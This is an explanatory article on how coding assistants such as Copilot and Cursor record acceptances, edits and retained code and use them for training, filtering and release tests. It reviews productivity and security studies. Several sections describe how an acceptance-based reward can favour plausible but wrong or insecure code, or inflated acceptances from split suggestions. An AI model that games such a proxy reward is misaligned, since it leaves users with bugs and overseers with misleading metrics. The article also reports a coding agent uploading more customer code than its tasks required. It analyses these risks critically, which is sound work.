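# Training coding assistants on user acceptance, edits and retained code

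## How coding assistants suggest code and record the user's response

A coding assistant is a program that uses a language model to suggest or write code, usually inside the developer's editor. GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and Cursor are two of the best known. Cursor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), but its engineers published their accounts of its training under the old name.

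Developers may accept a coding assistant's suggestion, ignore it, rewrite it, delete it an hour later, or tell the assistant that it misunderstood. The assistant logs much of this as implicit feedback, which is evidence about a suggestion that comes from users' ordinary actions rather than from ratings they were asked to give. Companies can use this feedback in three ways that are easy to confuse. In training, an acceptance can count as a reward, the number that training tries to raise. It can also be a label for a display filter, a separate model or rule that decides whether the user sees a suggestion. Finally, a company can test a new model before release by giving it to a random share of users and keeping it only if they accept more of its code. Companies often mention only the release test in public statements, so it is unclear whether the model was ever trained on acceptances.

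### A short coding session

Suppose a developer types the first line of a Python function, `def total_price(items):`. The coding assistant then suggests `return sum(item.price for item in items)` in grey text after the cursor. This suggestion is called a completion. The developer can press Tab to add it to the code or type something else to dismiss it.

The developer then decides that `price` is too vague a name and changes it to `unit_price` where the program defines its items. The function now refers to a name that no longer exists. The editor marks that line, which may be two screens away, and offers to change it too. Pressing Tab makes the change. Next-edit suggestions are proposals like this one, which change existing code and may be some distance from the cursor. Cursor's version is called Tab, after the key. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and according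 to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, it shows its prediction only when the model is confident enough.

For a larger job, the developer can use a chat panel to ask a coding agent, for example, to add discount codes to the checkout while keeping all the existing tests passing. The agent searches the project, reads files, edits several of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. According to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*, Copilot's agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code edits the files by default before the user chooses Keep or Undo. GitHub also runs a cloud agent that can take a task from a project's list of open issues, work unattended and then open a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main codebase.

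These three forms give the user very different things to judge. The user judges a completion of one or a few lines within seconds, but may have an afternoon's work to judge from an agent, and often responds with another message. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Composer, the model behind Cursor's agent, usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The signals they report include whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. They expect this delay to grow as agents take on longer tasks, and expect feedback to be less frequent but clearer because the user will be judging a finished result.

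### From opportunity to kept code

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, by GitHub staff (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), gives the most detailed public account of the log for code completions. It presents the logged events as a funnel.

A suggestion starts with an opportunity, a point in the code where the editor and the Copilot plugin decide by simple rules that a completion might be appropriate. The rules exclude a cursor in the middle of a word, for example. The plugin may then send the code around the cursor to a model on a remote server. If the developer has moved on before the answer arrives, the plugin drops it. Parth Thakkar, a programmer who reverse-engineered the plugin in 2022, found several more reasons a suggestion may never be shown. A small filter model cancels requests that look unpromising, and the plugin discards answers that repeat themselves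 (`foo = foo = foo`) or repeat what the developer has already typed.

Suggestions that remain after filtering appear on the screen as grey text, and the developer accepts or rejects them. Developers accept a suggestion deliberately, by pressing a key, but they usually reject one just by continuing to type, and the grey text disappears once the typed characters differ from it. Recorded rejections are therefore much less clear than acceptances, because they include both suggestions that developers read and disliked and suggestions they never looked at.

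After the developer accepts a suggestion, the code is in the file, and they may leave it, edit it or delete it. In the shop example, the completion passed every stage, and then the developer changed one name in it.

The shown rate is the share of opportunities in which a suggestion is shown, and the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that the user accepts. For Copilot in early 2022, Ziegler and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of 27%, with each user accepting an average of just over 31 completions a day. They cite 10% for IntelliCode Compose, an earlier Microsoft system, and suppose that the difference comes from the kinds of completion offered, or perhaps from the interface. Acceptance rates are weak evidence of which of two products has the better model.

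Even within one product, the acceptance rate should be read alongside the shown rate. In an invented example, an assistant has 1,000 opportunities to suggest code, shows 400 suggestions and has 108 accepted, so the shown rate is 40% and the acceptance rate is 27%. The company then stops showing 100 of the weaker suggestions, of which users would have accepted 8. Users now accept 100 of the 300 suggestions shown, and the acceptance rate rises to 33% although the model's output is the same. Sparing users 92 unwanted suggestions may well be worth the loss of 8 wanted ones, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't reveal that loss. The share of opportunities that end in an acceptance does, falling from 10.8% to 10%. Ziegler and colleagues also track this share, which they call "efficiency".

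### Checking whether the code stays

Code retention, which some sources call persistence, is the amount of accepted code that is still in the file or codebase after a set time. It is different from user retention, which is whether customers keep using or paying for the product. Code retention is worth measuring because an acceptance count treats a completion as a success even if the developer later finds it wrong and has wasted time reading and removing it.

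To check retention, the assistant has to compare the text it suggested with the text now in the file. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since people routinely adjust code after accepting it, so the comparison uses edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Changing `item.price` to `item.unit_price` takes five insertions, so the distance is 5, or 12.5% of the suggested line's 40 characters. Edit distance can also be counted in whole words. The developer changed one of the line's eight words, which happens to be 12.5% as well.

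Two descriptions of Copilot's checks are public, and they differ in detail.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Thakkar |
|---|---|---|
| Source | GitHub's usage data, early 2022 | the plugin's code, versions 1.57 and 1.65 |
| Time after acceptance | 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds | 15 and 30 seconds; 2, 5 and 10 minutes |
| What counts as kept | "unchanged": no modification; "mostly unchanged": Levenshtein distance below 33% | word-level edit distance below 50% of the suggestion's size, within a window around the insertion point |

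The shop developer's line counts as kept under both of the looser standards but not under the strict one. A good argument for the looser standards is that a long completion that needs a few corrections may still have saved work. However, edit distance counts changed characters, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning changed. If the developer had replaced `sum` with `max`, the distance would have been 3, smaller than for the change of name, but the function would have returned the price of the most expensive item instead of the total.

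Both sets of timers stop at ten minutes, which is too early to capture bugs found in code review the next day. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right waiting time. They note that if the wait is too long, the completion becomes part of the program and later changes to it provide little information about Copilot. For example, a developer may rewrite a function after a month because the requirements have changed.

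Thakkar also found that the plugin takes a snapshot of the code around a suggestion thirty seconds after the user accepts or rejects it. The plugin reconstructs the request it could have sent at that moment, guesses where the relevant code ends, and pairs that request with the code the developer had there. After a rejection, the pair contains the code the developer preferred, or at least the beginning of it. Thakkar suspected that GitHub used the snapshots to train its models, but called this speculation and doubted that code reaches a stable form within thirty seconds.

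### From a record to a reward

Engineers must convert logged user reactions into numbers before they can train a model on them. Reinforcement learning is one way to do this. Engineers treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For code completion, the situation is the code around the cursor, and the actions are all the texts the model might propose, including, in some designs, no text. The reward is a number that engineers assign to an action once they know its outcome. In the simplest scheme, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 1 and an ignored one gets 0.

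Training then proceeds in rounds. The policy chooses its actions with some randomness, so that it doesn't propose the same thing every time. The system records the rewards and raises the probability of the actions that earned more. If developers who begin a function like `total_price` tend to accept the one-line `sum` and ignore a six-line loop that does the same job, the one-line version becomes more probable in similar situations. Correctness affects training only through the reward, so a wrong one-line version that developers accept earns as much as a correct one.

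Cursor trains both Tab and Composer by reinforcement learning on its users' reactions. Companies can also use acceptances without training the code-writing model on them, either to label data for a display filter or to help decide, in a release test, which version to ship. These uses can be hard to tell apart from outside the company, as GitHub's statements show. When GitHub announced its new data policy in 2026, it wrote that it had begun to include interaction data from Microsoft employees in training and had seen higher acceptance rates in multiple languages. Here the acceptance rate is a measure of the finished model. GitHub also listed outputs that users accept or modify among the data it may collect for training, but it didn't explain how training would use the acceptances. They might serve as a reward or as a way to choose good examples for the model to imitate.

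### Users, paid raters and automatic tests

Companies can also check whether code is good by paying people to compare answers or by running automatic tests on it.

The obvious advantage of implicit feedback is its volume. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. Many of those presumably show the user no suggestion, but even a small fraction would be far more than paid workers could label. Each extra reaction costs the company almost nothing, because users produce it while doing their own work. But the company must pay for systems that collect the data and release new versions quickly, and a worse model annoys the users who receive it while the company is learning that it is worse.

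A paid rater typically reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, following written guidelines. The company pays for the time each judgement takes, which is longer when the code is difficult. In return, it gets information that a user's log can't supply. The rater sees both alternatives, while the user normally reacts to a single suggestion, and the rater can also give reasons or look specifically for security holes. But the rater lacks the developer's knowledge of the project, such as whether the shop's prices include tax.

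Automatic tests run the code and check whether it behaves as the test writers specified. Once somebody has written the tests and set up a simulated environment to run them in, a company can repeat them as often as its hardware allows, and fatigue and flattery don't affect the results. Tests can establish whether code is correct in some cases where users and raters can't tell by reading it. But they miss any fault that nobody wrote a test for, so a faulty program can pass a thin set of tests. They also don't measure whether the code is readable or whether it is what the user wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated environments as the main way of training models like Composer, and a very successful one. They explain that they add real users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

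Offline evaluation can overstate how well a tool performs with real users. Ziegler and colleagues cite an older test of Microsoft's IntelliCode, a tool that suggested method names. The correct name was among its top five suggestions 90% of the time in offline evaluation, but 70% of the time with real users.

### Whose reactions the companies may use

The reactions available for training come from those users whose contracts and settings allow it, and these are by no means a random sample.

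GitHub has recorded how users respond to Copilot's suggestions since the 2021 preview. The preview's terms covered suggestions that users accepted, modified and accepted, or dismissed, and let GitHub share this information with Microsoft and with OpenAI, which supplied the model, to improve the product. Users who objected had to ask to be removed from the preview. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), on 24 April 2026 GitHub began training on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out. The data include prompts, suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names, navigation patterns and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside model companies to train their own models.

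Private code is only partly protected from use in training. GitHub doesn't train on code that is merely stored in a private repository. But when a developer opens a private file and Copilot reads part of it to make a suggestion, that part becomes an input, which GitHub may use for training unless the developer opts out. The opt-out is a switch in the account's Copilot settings labelled "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training", according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*, and anyone who had already refused data collection for product improvement stays opted out. Under the terms of service, GitHub stops collecting and using a person's inputs and outputs for training from the date they opt out, but the terms contain no promise to undo earlier training.

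Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers are exempt, as is any repository that an enterprise owns. ITPro also lists student and teacher accounts as exempt. The terms apply the training clause to individual licences generally, so it covers Copilot Max, a newer paid plan for individuals. Brethof AI also lists Max among the plans whose data GitHub may use.

Cursor doesn't train on a customer's data when the Privacy Mode setting is on. If a user turns it off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store and train on codebase data, prompts, code snippets and "editor actions", a phrase broad enough to include acceptances and rejections. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found the same clause in the version dated 3 September 2026, before the change of name. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams, and administrators can prevent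 members from turning it off. A post on Cursor's forum, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, quotes a statement on the company's security page that more than half of users have Privacy Mode on.

SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, had a coding agent named Grok Build before Cursor adopted it. The tool runs in the terminal, a text window where developers type commands. A July 2026 changelog in Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026) records a settings page on coding data, retention and training where users opt in or out. Earlier that month, a security researcher had reported that the tool was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. The company promised to delete everything it had received up to then, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). A training opt-out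 controls what a company does with the code it receives, but users still depend on the software to send only what it needs.

Together, these rules exclude most people who write code under a company's contract from the training data, including all of Copilot's business customers and Cursor's teams unless somebody changes the default. They also exclude students and teachers on Copilot, and anyone who opts out. The remaining users skew towards individuals on free or personal plans, many of whom presumably work alone or on small projects. GitHub also uses Microsoft employees' data and planned to add its own employees' data, which brings back some corporate programming, but only from one corporate family with its own habits and tools. This imbalance matters because developers respond to suggestions differently. Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance rates vary significantly across Copilot's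 users, so a model trained on the remaining group learns that group's threshold for accepting suggestions.

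## What an acceptance says about the user

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub studied whether developers who accept more of Copilot's suggestions also benefit more from it. They asked developers how productive they felt and compared the answers with logs of the suggestions each had accepted and kept.

### Acceptance and feeling productive

The researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were using Copilot's free preview for everyday programming and had agreed to receive messages. In February and early March 2022 they received 2,047 responses that they could match to four weeks of usage data, about 12% of the number emailed. In the paper's introduction they give the number of responses as 2,631 without explaining the difference, though the larger figure may include people whose usage data they couldn't find.

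Respondents rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the others covered topics like frustration, learning, staying in the flow and time spent searching for examples. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so the researchers averaged all twelve into one score for perceived productivity.

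They then calculated the correlation between each usage measure and that score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of suggestions shown (the acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.23 |
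| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.22 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per hour of coding | 0.16 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of accepted suggestions | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of accepted suggestions | 0.00 |

The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, ahead of every measure of code retention, but the correlation was still weak at 0.24. Squaring it gives 0.058, which means the acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variance in perceived productivity between developers.

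The acceptance rate's lead over the next two measures is also tiny, and those measures partly reflect acceptance, because a developer has to accept a suggestion before it can stay in the file. The last two rows separate retention from acceptance by counting only accepted code. On those measures, developers who kept nearly everything they accepted felt hardly more productive than those who soon changed much of it.

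This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who had expected retention to be the better guide. In hindsight, they suggest that a rough template the developer can adapt may be worth more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. People who like Copilot may also press Tab more readily and rate it higher in a survey. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation they found can't establish a cause. They point out that a developer whose faulty Tab key accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions wouldn't become more productive.

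Developers can also be happy with an assistant whose suggestions they mostly reject. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout involving more than 400 developers at the software company. They accepted 33% of suggestions but gave satisfaction scores of 72%. They accepted 20% of suggested lines, which implies that they rejected long suggestions more often than short ones.

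Ziegler and colleagues recommend using the acceptance rate to compare small changes to a model, which is roughly what a release test does, but they warn against optimising it blindly. If Copilot split each suggestion in half and offered the halves one after the other, one acceptance would become two, and the developer would be no better off. This risk is greater when a company uses acceptances as a training reward than when it uses them only in a release test, because training reinforces whatever behaviour increases acceptances.

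### Who is coding, and when

The same researchers also looked at what affects the acceptance rate. TypeScript, JavaScript and Python were the most common languages among Copilot's users, and the acceptance rate was higher for JavaScript and Python. These two languages don't require programmers to declare what type of data each variable holds. Older completion tools rely on those declarations, so Copilot may have had less competition there. The acceptance rate explains only a small share of the variance in perceived productivity, and differences between languages account for only 17% of that share.

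Acceptance also seemed to depend on the time of day and week. Users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings, nights and early mornings, and 21.2% during working hours. All three figures are below the 27% average among survey respondents, who were evidently a little keener on Copilot than users in general.

Acceptance is higher at weekends largely because different people are coding then, rather than because the same people relax and check less. The weekend coders may be working on personal projects, for which it is easier to suggest code. Ziegler and colleagues ran a regression and found that acceptance depended on who was coding and whether they were keeping to their usual schedule, and that the hour itself made very little difference. People who mostly code on weekdays accept less than people who mostly code at weekends, whatever the day.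 Developers also accept up to about two percentage points more at their usual times than at unusual ones, so a weekday programmer who opens the editor on a Sunday accepts fewer suggestions than normal.

If the individual users whose reactions companies can train on resemble the weekend programmers, the training data come from people who accept comparatively readily.

### The developer's state of mind

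The same developer may also accept a suggestion at one moment and ignore it at another. In the shop function from earlier, a developer who has typed `def total_price(items):` and paused to think about how to add up the prices will probably read the grey text and press Tab. If the same developer already has a loop in mind, they keep typing, and the log records a rejection of the same line.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tried to observe what programmers do that the log doesn't record. They gave 21 programmers from their own organisation short coding tasks with Copilot, most of them in Python. Eleven had never used Copilot before. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled every stretch between two logged events with one of twelve states, such as writing new code, checking a suggestion or debugging. The researchers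 call these labels CUPS (CodeRec User Programming States). The programmers saw 1,096 suggestions according to the paper's introduction, but 1,024 according to a later section, which gives an acceptance rate of 34%.

Acceptance varied enormously with the state. Programmers accepted 80% of the suggestions that appeared while they were checking what Copilot had offered, 12% while they were thinking about what to write next, and 7% while they were writing new code. (The running text gives a lower figure of 70% for checking, but the pattern is the same.)

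Programmers often write a comment describing the code they want so that Copilot will supply it. They accepted only about 11% of suggestions while they were still writing the comment, but 81% of these attempts to get code ended in an acceptance. Many of the earlier rejections presumably meant only that the programmer hadn't finished describing the code.

The same group used these labels to test how well a model can predict an acceptance. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about a display filter, they trained a model on data from all but one of the programmers and tested it on the one left out. The model predicted acceptance and rejection with 61.9% accuracy without the programmer's state as an input, and 83.6% with it.

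The first figure is even worse than it looks, because these programmers rejected about two thirds of suggestions, so always guessing "rejected" would have done at least as well. The second figure probably overstates how much the state labels help, because the programmers chose them afterwards, when they could see on the recording what they had done. One of the twelve states is even defined as accepting a suggestion now and planning to check it later. With only 21 people and some circularity in the labels, the exact size of the improvement shouldn't carry much weight. Still, acceptance seems to depend heavily on what the developer is doing, and the log mostly doesn't record that.

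Developers ignore suggestions while writing comments, so a display filter can use this pattern to hide suggestions at those times. But using the same rejections as a training signal lowers the reward for code that may have been good.

### Accepting first and checking later

The programmers in the 2022 study often pressed Tab before they had decided whether they wanted the code. Mozannar and colleagues call this "deferring thought" and counted 61 instances, which would be about one in six of all acceptances.

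They give two reasons for it. Copilot showed its suggestions in plain grey, while accepted code appears in the editor's usual colours, which make it easier to read. Copilot also often suggested code one line at a time, so the programmer had to accept several lines to see where the suggestions were leading. In one of their examples, Copilot suggests a line that calls a function named `cost`, which doesn't exist yet, and then suggests the function a few lines later. The programmer can't properly judge the call without seeing the function.

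Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking them, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The length of a suggestion did not significantly affect whether they put off checking. About half of the time, they checked the code immediately after accepting it. When the researchers included this later checking, the average time spent verifying such a suggestion rose from about 3 seconds to 15. A company that measures only the time between display and Tab would therefore conclude that these decisions were easy.

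Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferred checking inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend counting accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. In the GitHub survey, retention was a poorer guide than acceptance to how productive people felt, but the two groups wanted the measure for different purposes. Retention can be better evidence that the developer wanted this particular code, even if acceptance is better evidence that the developer enjoys using the tool.

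### Why developers press Tab

An acceptance looks the same in the log whatever the reason for it, and the evidence for the possible reasons is uneven.

The simplest explanation for an acceptance is that the developer has read the code and thinks it is right. This fits the 2022 study, in which programmers accepted most of the suggestions they were checking and left most of those alone afterwards. GitHub's usage data suggest that it can't be the whole explanation, since on average 64% of a user's accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and only 46% after ten minutes. These figures don't measure whether the unchanged code works.

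Developers may also accept code as a useful start. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a blog post on the survey, states that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. None of the twelve survey statements asked about this, so it is an inference from the correlations. The usage data give it some support. Ten minutes after acceptance, 76% of suggestions were at least mostly unchanged, including about 30% that had received small edits. Developers could have made those edits to adapt a template, but they could also have been correcting mistakes they had missed when they accepted the code.

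A third possibility is that the developer sees the code is wrong but expects fixing it to be quicker than writing it from scratch. This is plausible, though I know of no direct measurement of it. It differs from the useful start because the suggestion may save the developer some typing without giving them any ideas.

In their 2023 model of when a suggestion saves time, Mozannar and colleagues assume that writing code after a rejection takes longer than editing code after an acceptance.

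The best direct evidence supports a more modest reason for accepting a suggestion, that the developer wants to see the code in place before deciding whether to keep it. The programmers in the 2022 study labelled these moments themselves. Because the developer accepts the code before judging it, only whether they later edit it, delete it or leave it unchanged can show what they decided.

### Feeling faster and being faster

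The GitHub survey measured perceived productivity, which can differ a great deal from the time a task takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured both.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported how long each task took, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

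Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. All of them said they had to modify its code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Even so, 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues think so many continued because they were getting something of value from it, possibly less effort rather than more speed. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. A company that saw only the acceptances and the continued use would have had no reason to suspect that the developers had slowed down.

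Becker and colleagues warn that their trial doesn't show that AI slows down most programmers, and they found signs that the slowdown was worse on tasks the developers already knew how to do. MIT Sloan describes three earlier field experiments in which access to Copilot raised the number of tasks developers completed each week by 26% on average. Recent hires and junior developers gained 27% to 39%, and senior developers 8% to 13%. Becker and colleagues object that such counts can rise when developers split the same work into smaller pieces, so they defined their trial's tasks in advance.

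METR's result also no longer describes the current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) discusses a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

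Neither result rules out zero effect, but both probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One of them avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding these developers up by then, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

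Users' estimates of how much AI speeds them up have meanwhile become much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much it increased the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the gap may come from people using AI for things that are quick to make but not very important, such as an interactive dashboard. METR is cautious about these figures because of the misjudgements in its first trial. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

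The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone AI, so it did not need to find people willing to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment did not measure the gain over working without AI, but its result makes a slowdown like that of early 2025 hard to imagine for this kind of task.

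An acceptance records the decision of the developer who asked for the code, but not the time a colleague spends reviewing it. That review time can keep a faster developer from making the team faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed work records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

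## How far accepted code is correct code

In this section, code is correct if it does what the developer intended, including in cases the developer didn't check. Those cases matter most, because a developer who checked everything would rarely accept a wrong suggestion.

Suppose the shop developer wants a function that returns the average price of the items in a basket, and 0 if the basket is empty. After `def average_price(items):`, an assistant might suggest any of these lines.

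| Response | Correct? | Suggested line | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Yes | `return sum(i.price for i in items) / len(items) if items else 0` | It works for every basket. |
| Accepted | No | `return sum(i.price for i in items) / len(items)` | It works when the developer tries it on three items, but crashes on an empty basket because it divides by zero. |
| Rejected | Yes | `return mean([i.price for i in items] or [0])` | It works for every basket, but the developer doesn't recognise the `or [0]` trick and keeps typing. |
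| Rejected | No | `return sum(items) / len(items)` | It tries to add up the items instead of their prices, and the developer notices. |

The log contains the first column but not the second. If acceptance is the reward, the line that crashes may receive more reward across many users than the line that works, because the crashing line is shorter and easier to read.

### Two models that are equally often right

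In an invented example, models A and B each make 1,000 suggestions, of which 70% are correct. Developers accept 40% of the correct suggestions from either model. But model B's mistakes are harder to spot, so developers accept 35% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 20% of model A's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 280 of 700 | 280 of 700 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 60 of 300 | 105 of 300 |
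| Acceptance rate | 34% | 38.5% |
| Correct share of accepted code | 82% | 73% |

Model B has the higher acceptance rate, and its users end up with more bugs. Let *c* be the share of suggestions that are correct, *a* the share of correct suggestions that developers accept, and *w* the share of wrong suggestions that they accept. The acceptance rate is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*w*, and the correct share of accepted code is *ca* divided by that sum. Raising *w* therefore increases the acceptance rate and lowers the correct share.

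Model A could also reach an acceptance rate of 38.5% by making fewer mistakes. If developers still accepted 40% of its correct suggestions and 20% of its wrong ones, 92.5% of its suggestions would have to be correct, and 96% of the accepted code would then be correct. A company that saw only the acceptance rate couldn't tell that this model was much better than model B.

A release test based on acceptance would favour model B over model A. A display filter trained on acceptances would count model B's 105 accepted mistakes as suggestions worth showing. A training reward based on acceptance would reinforce mistakes that the developer doesn't catch.

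The example assumes that developers accept correct code equally often from both models, which may not be true of real models. Comparing real models requires studies that measure both acceptance and results.

### Acceptance compared with results

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 243 programmers, about 80% of them students. They had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could in a web editor, which ran each submission against private tests. One group worked without AI, while the others had either code completions or a chat window, powered by models of different strengths. The completions came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama (7 billion and 34 billion parameters).

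Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Across completions and chat, those with GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster, those with the larger CodeLlama were 64 seconds faster, and those with the smaller CodeLlama were 10 seconds slower. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and no model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

The models ranked differently by acceptance rate. Programmers accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's completions, 9% of the smaller CodeLlama's and 5% of the larger CodeLlama's. The gap between the two CodeLlamas could be chance (p = 0.19), so the study doesn't establish that people preferred the weaker model. But a company choosing between the two by acceptance rate would have had no reason to pick the larger one, which seemed to save time.

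The programmers' comments may explain why a model with so few acceptances could still be useful. Of those who commented on the larger CodeLlama's completions, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Suggestions like that are annoying, but a programmer can dismiss them at a glance.

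Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted completions were still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Completions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama lasted more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama, so retention matched the time savings better than acceptance rates did. In GitHub's survey, retention did not track how productive people felt any better than acceptance did. Lasting a minute is also weak evidence that code is correct.

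*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared users' choices with benchmark scores. The researchers built a VS Code extension that showed two completions from different models, one above the other in random order. Users pressed Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, and each choice counted as a vote for the model behind it. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models while doing their own work. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared.

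The researchers ranked the models by these votes and compared the result with three benchmarks that score code automatically. The rank correlations were between −0.15 and 0.10, so a model's rank on the benchmarks barely predicted its rank among users. The correlation with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, was 0.62.

Chi and colleagues didn't test whether the completions people chose were correct, so the mismatch doesn't show that users chose wrong code. They attribute it to differences in the tasks. Their users were mostly filling gaps in existing code, in 103 programming languages, while benchmarks tend to set self-contained problems in one language. Ten models are also very few for a rank correlation, and even 0.62 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, at least one factor unrelated to correctness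 affected the votes, since people were less likely to accept either completion when the pair took longer to arrive.

Both studies used models that are now long out of date, so their rankings are only of historical interest. But the difference between what people accept and what helps them depends partly on people, so better models may not remove it.

### Insecure code that works

Security flaws are a likely source of accepted mistakes, because a program with a security hole usually works normally until somebody attacks it. Suppose the shop's search page builds its database query like this:

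`"SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

A customer who searches for `teapot` gets teapots, but one who types a quotation mark followed by database commands may be able to make the database run them. Programmers call this SQL injection. A developer who tries the search with a few ordinary words will see nothing wrong.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early user study by Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh (2023) found that people with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code and more confident that it was secure. *HiLDe* (2025), a paper on interfaces for code generation, lists several other studies in which programmers using language models often wrote less secure code. These results also come from older assistants.

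In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related programming tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the more complex tasks. But nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it, even though the researchers had told them security would count. Many didn't realise their finished code was insecure.

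The experiment therefore gives little reason to blame Copilot for the insecure code. But it suggests that acceptances from these developers would be a poor way to teach a model about security, since many of them couldn't tell when the code was insecure.

Developers can also be wary of AI code in general without checking the code they are given. Most of the 14 participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive work. But in the coding sessions, none mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems on their own.

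Baumann and colleagues looked for the same problem in everyday use by collecting almost 18,000 recorded sessions with coding agents from developers of public projects who had opted in. They call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's history). They compare these sessions with collaborative ones, in which the developer and the agent both wrote some of the code.

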